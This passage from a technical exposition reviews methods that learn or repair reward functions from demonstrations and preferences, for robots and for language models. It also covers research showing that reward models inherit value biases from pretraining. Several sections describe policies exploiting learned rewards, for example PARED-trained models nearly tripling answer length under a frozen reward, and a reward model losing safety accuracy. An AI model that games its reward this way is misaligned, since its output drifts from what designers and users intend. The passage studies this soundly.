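Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it.

1. A policy trains on the current reward.
2. A judge compares trajectories from this policy with trajectories from the reference policy.
3. A neural network learns a correction for each transition, so that the corrected reward agrees with the comparisons.
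4. The process repeats with the corrected reward.

The third step can correct the reward in more than one way. Suppose the highway reward gives 10 to a trajectory in which the cars block the on-ramp and 6 to an ordinary drive from the reference policy, and the judge prefers the ordinary drive. The correction could lower the first score below 6 or raise the second above 10. Raising the second would teach the agent to copy the reference policy's mediocre driving, so PBRR tends to lower the score of the worse trajectory. It also avoids changing the scores of pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

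Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements based on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour. It also assumes that the judge compares every possible trajectory from one policy with every possible trajectory from the other, and that training finds the best policy for each reward. A judge with a systematic bias would violate the first assumption.

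In the experiments, a program supplied noisy preferences based on the true reward. On all four tasks, PBRR's final performance matched or beat that of every other method, including those that learned a reward from scratch, and its policies outperformed the reference policy. These results are averages of only three runs per task.

The researchers also ran a relearning test on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. New policies with different random starting points reached near-optimal performance on all three, so the repaired rewards avoided the failure that McKinney and colleagues had found. Training for longer than during the repair did not reduce performance on the traffic task and improved it on the pandemic task, but performance on the insulin task eventually declined.

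The decline fits the selection example. Each round of repair corrects errors that the current policy has found, and a longer search can find others. PBRR began with hand-written rewards, so these experiments do not show whether it would work as well on a reward learned from flawed demonstrations.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This limits the reward's usefulness, because one reason to keep a learned reward is to train a stronger agent on it later, and a stronger agent searches more thoroughly even in the same number of steps.

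## Rewards from human text and demonstrations in language models

Designers of language models also learn a reward from recorded behaviour and then use it to train a policy. The recorded behaviour consists of written answers, which are much easier to compare with the policy's own behaviour than a robot's movements are. As with robots, the learned reward may favour good answers or merely answers that share the writers' habits.

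### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their survey, Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The policy is the language model, the state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. A demonstration is a prompt with a written answer. The discount factor sets how much brevity matters. If it is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300.

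Designers of language models know the transition rule exactly, because each new token is added to the end of the text. Offline ML-IRL needed a world model to predict where a robot's actions would lead, and D-REX had to run a disrupted policy in its environment. A language model can generate thousands of trial answers without any outside environment, though this takes computing time. This holds only within a single answer, because the rule doesn't determine what a person will reply or what a web search will return.

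The usual way to learn from written answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning applied to text. As with other behavioural cloning, errors can compound, and the bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the answer's length. The survey also gives a bound that grows linearly with length, but it requires an expert who can correct the model's own attempts. Stored answers cannot provide these corrections, so reward-learning methods instead contrast the model's attempts with the stored answers.

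### Scoring written answers against the model's own

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, derive this contrast from the likelihood of the demonstrations. They assume that the policy maximises the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The best policy then gives each answer the probability

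P(answer) = P₀(answer) · exp(r / λ) / Z

where P₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The learner looks for the reward whose best policy makes the written answers most probable. Raising the reward of a written answer makes it more probable, but its probability also depends, through Z, on the rewards of all the other answers the policy might give. Each update therefore raises the reward of a written answer and lowers the reward of an answer the current policy generates for the same prompt.

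Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, 80% of writers give A, and λ is 1. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the updates stop when A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, the same gap as in the earlier 80/20 example. If the starting model already gives A 90% of the time, they stop when B's reward is 0.81 higher, which lowers the policy's probability of A to 80%. The learned reward is a correction to one particular starting model, so a designer who used the second reward without that model would choose B, even though most writers gave A.

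### Fitting the reward first

Li and colleagues built two algorithms on this contrast. Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) trains a separate reward model. In principle it alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but in their experiments they fitted the reward to the whole dataset before training the policy, which makes that version a form of reward pre-training. Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) instead uses the logarithm of P/P₀ as the reward and adjusts the language model directly, generating new answers for contrast as training continues.

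The RFT experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model with 1 billion. The demonstrations were 10,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's HH dataset, which labels the more helpful or harmless answer in each pair. RFT's answers scored higher than SFT's, but the reward model that judged them had also selected the demonstrations, which makes the test less independent.

Comparing preferred and rejected answers gives more direct evidence that a model learns something about quality from the contrast. Li and colleagues trained every method only on preferred answers, then measured the probabilities of both answers in held-out pairs. SFT made the rejected answers more probable, while RFT and IRFT made the preferred ones more probable.

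In a larger test, IRFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six public benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03 after training on 50,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), an earlier method and a special case of IRFT that generates answers less often, reached 61.02. The contrast therefore seems to have helped, but generating answers more often made almost no difference.

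*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) also fits a reward once. It trains a classifier on two sets of answers and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. If the two sets are expert demonstrations and answers from a small initial model, the classifier can tell them apart by vocabulary and formatting without learning whether an answer is good.

They address this by training a copy of the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then contrasting the copy's answers with the initial model's. The two models share most of their writing habits, so the differences between them are more likely to reflect what the copy learned from the demonstrations. This worked better than either version that used the demonstrations themselves as the positive examples.

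GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 answers for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task. The models were GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. The researchers had the SFT model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, rather than training a policy on the reward. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with two alternatives.

| Task | Alternative | Demonstration-based reward wins | Loses |
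|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT model without selection | 67.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Selection by a preference-based reward | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | SFT model without selection | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Selection by a preference-based reward | 31.8% | 38.3% |

The reward performed about as well as one learned from preference labels, without needing any such labels. But GPT-4 both provided the demonstrations and judged the answers, so some of the wins may reflect a bias toward answers like its own.

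### Alternating between the reward and the policy

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, apply the likelihood approach of Offline ML-IRL to text, again updating the reward and the policy in turn. Each round has two steps:

1. The current policy answers each prompt. The reward model learns from these answers with the Bradley-Terry rule, treating the demonstration as the preferred answer and the policy's answer as the rejected one.
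2. Reinforcement learning improves the policy under the new reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The first experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of online posts for summarising. The demonstrations were 10,000 summaries written by a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The policy, a model with 1 billion parameters, first learned from them by SFT. A GPT-4 model judged the policy's summaries better than the larger model's in 24% of comparisons after SFT, and in 33% after several rounds of reward and policy training. The reward model also became more accurate on human preference labels that were not in its training data.

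These demonstrations came from a model that had learned from human preference labels, so the smaller model could benefit from those labels indirectly and required no new ones.

In the second experiment, both the reward model and the policy started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the demonstrations came from UltraChat. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, rose from 5.37 to 6.60 after two rounds. SPIN reached 6.16 after its first round and fell to 3.29 after its second.

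The reward model's results were less consistent. RewardBench is a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| RewardBench category | Starting model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

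The average improved by almost 14 points, but accuracy on safety fell to about chance. This may be because the UltraChat dialogues rarely involve dangerous requests, which would give the reward model little opportunity to learn that a refusal can be the better answer. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result shows that a reward learned from good demonstrations can become worse at recognising a quality those demonstrations may rarely show.

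### A reward with eight readable features

Designers cannot see what a large reward model rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which restricts the reward to a few named features so that designers can inspect it.

1. A program converts each answer into eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a 27-billion-parameter language model, the shares of five topics, and the answer's length.
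2. A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers, using the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to an answer being a demonstration.
3. The policy trains on this reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The program keeps refitting the classifier on recent answers.

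The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations in reply to HH prompts, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own classifier, so the same feature could count for more with children than with adults. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy with the original model on 800 cases. The table gives the share of wins, excluding ties.

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
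|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here each pair consisted of a demonstration and an answer from the policy.

PARED worked best after SFT, where it also beat training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This suggests that PARED learned from the demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. The advantage did not hold for every model. On Gemma 3-4B after SFT, training on the average won 75.9% of comparisons with the original model, while PARED won 61.8%.

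PARED also tests the effect of freezing a reward fitted to demonstrations. Training the SFT model on a frozen classifier increased its average answer length from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. This happened because the classifier gave positive weights to both length and its square, so longer answers tended to earn more reward even when they were already far longer than the demonstrations. The feeding robot's learned reward failed similarly, continuing to rise after the spoon had passed the mouth.

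By the end of training, the frozen classifier scored a random demonstration above a random policy answer only about 8% of the time. With refitting, the average answer stayed near 648 tokens. The researchers then repeated the comparison without the length feature.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
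| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With length removed from its features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one. A pre-trained reward can therefore work if it has no feature that the policy can easily exploit, but the researchers identified length as the problem only after a policy had exploited it. Wiliński and colleagues report a similar problem in VARL, a concurrent method from another group. Its classifiers exploited length when they were given whole stories, and training was more stable when they were given summarised features.

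### Better answers or familiar ones

Recognising an expert's answer is easier than recognising a good one. In a separate test, PARED's classifiers scored a GPT-5.1 answer above another model's answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the researchers used the same reward to choose the best of 16 answers from that other model, the chosen answer beat a random one in only 58% of non-tied comparisons. The 16 answers were often similar, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest could be because some features that identify the expert are poor indicators of which answer is better.

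The answers chosen for comparison affect which features the reward can learn, and when the reward function is fitted affects how far a policy can exploit those features.

| Method | Answers scored higher | Answers scored lower | Timing of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, as tested | Demonstrations | Starting policy's | Before policy training |
| IRFT | Demonstrations | Latest policy's | During policy training |
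| *InverseRLignment* | SFT model's | Initial model's | Once, to select answers |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | Demonstrations | Latest policy's | In turn with the policy |
| PARED | Demonstrations | Recent policy's | Before training, then repeatedly |

Like the contrast methods for robots, all five can reward an error that is more common in the demonstrations than in the comparison data. Suppose 20% of human writers answer a certain question with a popular misconception, and the starting model does so 5% of the time. An ideal classifier gives the misconception a log-odds reward of ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39 and the correct answer ln(0.80 / 0.95) = −0.17.

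How far a policy follows this frozen reward depends on the weight λ of the penalty for leaving the starting model.

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | How often the policy repeats the misconception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 96% |

The policy repeats the misconception exactly as often as the writers do with a weight of 1, and more often with a smaller weight. Refitting would stop the rise at about 20%, the writers' rate.

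A language model learns from a great deal of human text before this training, so it may make many common human errors. As before, the contrast penalises an error only if the model makes it more often than the demonstrators do.

*InverseRLignment* contrasts an SFT model with the initial model, which helps with formatting and vocabulary but not with the misconception. If SFT teaches the model to repeat the misconception 20% of the time, the classifier's two classes contain it at the same rates as before, 20% and 5%. Sun and van der Schaar themselves warn that demonstrations can carry the prejudices of their sources.

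PARED's narrow features offer some protection, because two answers with the same topic, length and scores earn the same reward even if only one contains the misconception. PARED therefore can't favour the misconception directly, but it also can't penalise it unless the model that scores helpfulness detects the mistake. The coefficients show how much weight the helpfulness score has, but not why an answer received that score.

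None of the four papers tested demonstrators with a known common error, and most of the demonstrations came from language models, including GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The experiments are therefore good evidence that demonstrations contain usable information about quality, but we can learn little from them about the errors of human writers. The closest test described so far is Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which a likelihood method learned to favour a placeholder that most of the simulated demonstrators used.

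### Preferences that come from the starting model

Designers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so bias may come from that model's training text as well as from the demonstrators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether starting from a pretrained model affects what the finished reward model scores highly.

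They examined ten publicly released reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They wrote 54 prompts that asked for a one-word answer. Half asked for the best thing, with wordings such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half for the worst.

The possible answers came from two word lists that psychologists had developed and validated. One covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers ranked the words by reward for every model and prompt, then compared the median ranks of the lists.

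Given a prompt for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Given a prompt for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave certain words higher rewards would rank them higher for both prompts.

The differences had effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, which means the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed a bell curve, the average of one would exceed about two thirds of the values in the other. This is a moderate difference in emphasis. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among the ten words with the highest rewards. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

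A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they may partly reflect a preference for the words themselves.

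### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The ten released models also differ in size and training data. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models that designers turn into reward models.

They measured the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the two lists. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, and these preferences again reversed for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it was present before anyone trained a reward model.

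They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The previous sections used a policy's log-probability as a reward, and the ratio of two policies' probabilities works similarly: it is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. But the plain log-ratio gives extreme scores to meaningless tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers corrected for this with the score

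½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models assign to a token. If q is one in a hundred million and p is one in a trillion, the log-ratio is 9.2, but the score is only about 0.00000005. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the log-ratio is just 1.6, but the score is 0.48.

To check the score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score ranked those ten words highest. They then applied it to the change from Gemma to Llama, with the prompt about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting symbol.

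"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size in almost every case.

### What more preference data changed

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the difference between the two models' word rankings was largest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps. During those steps, scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based model. The rankings then settled, but a gap remained.

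They tested how the amount of data affected the gap, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The gap shrank with more data and largely closed at around 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset made little difference.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both other models at the largest amount of data. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may also preserve its preferences.

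This evidence bears directly on rewards learned from demonstrations. Li and colleagues fitted their reward model to 10,000 demonstrations, as did Zeng and colleagues for TL;DR, and both started from a pretrained language model. If demonstrations change a starting model's preferences no faster than preference labels do, the learned rewards could retain much of those preferences. PARED's small classifier has no pretrained preferences of its own, but it relies on a large language model for its helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

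The study traces the differences to pretraining, but not to particular texts or to errors by the people who wrote them. It also has no intended reward with which to decide whether "freedom" or "love" is the better answer. The results therefore show that reward models with different starting points differ measurably in their values. They do not show an inherited bias as defined earlier, which requires a demonstrator who departs from their own goal.

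### From the reward to the trained policy

Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models. They infer that the differences would affect a trained policy because the differences appear among the highest-scoring words, which training would make more common.

The formula for the best policy supports this in principle. Suppose a starting model is equally likely to answer "Freedom" or "Love", and λ is 1. After training with a reward model that scores "Love" 1 point higher, the policy answers "Love" 73% of the time, compared with 27% if the reward model scores "Freedom" 1 point higher. But the study compared ranks, which don't measure how many points separate two words, so its results don't show how large the effect would be. Its main tests also used one-word answers, and a preference between single words might matter less in a long answer.

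Christian and colleagues cite Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed value trade-offs in language models during reinforcement learning from human feedback and reported that models with different starting points became more alike but did not converge. This is evidence about trained policies, and the lasting difference could come from the policy's starting point rather than the reward model's. A direct test would train copies of one policy with two reward models that differ only in the language model each started from.
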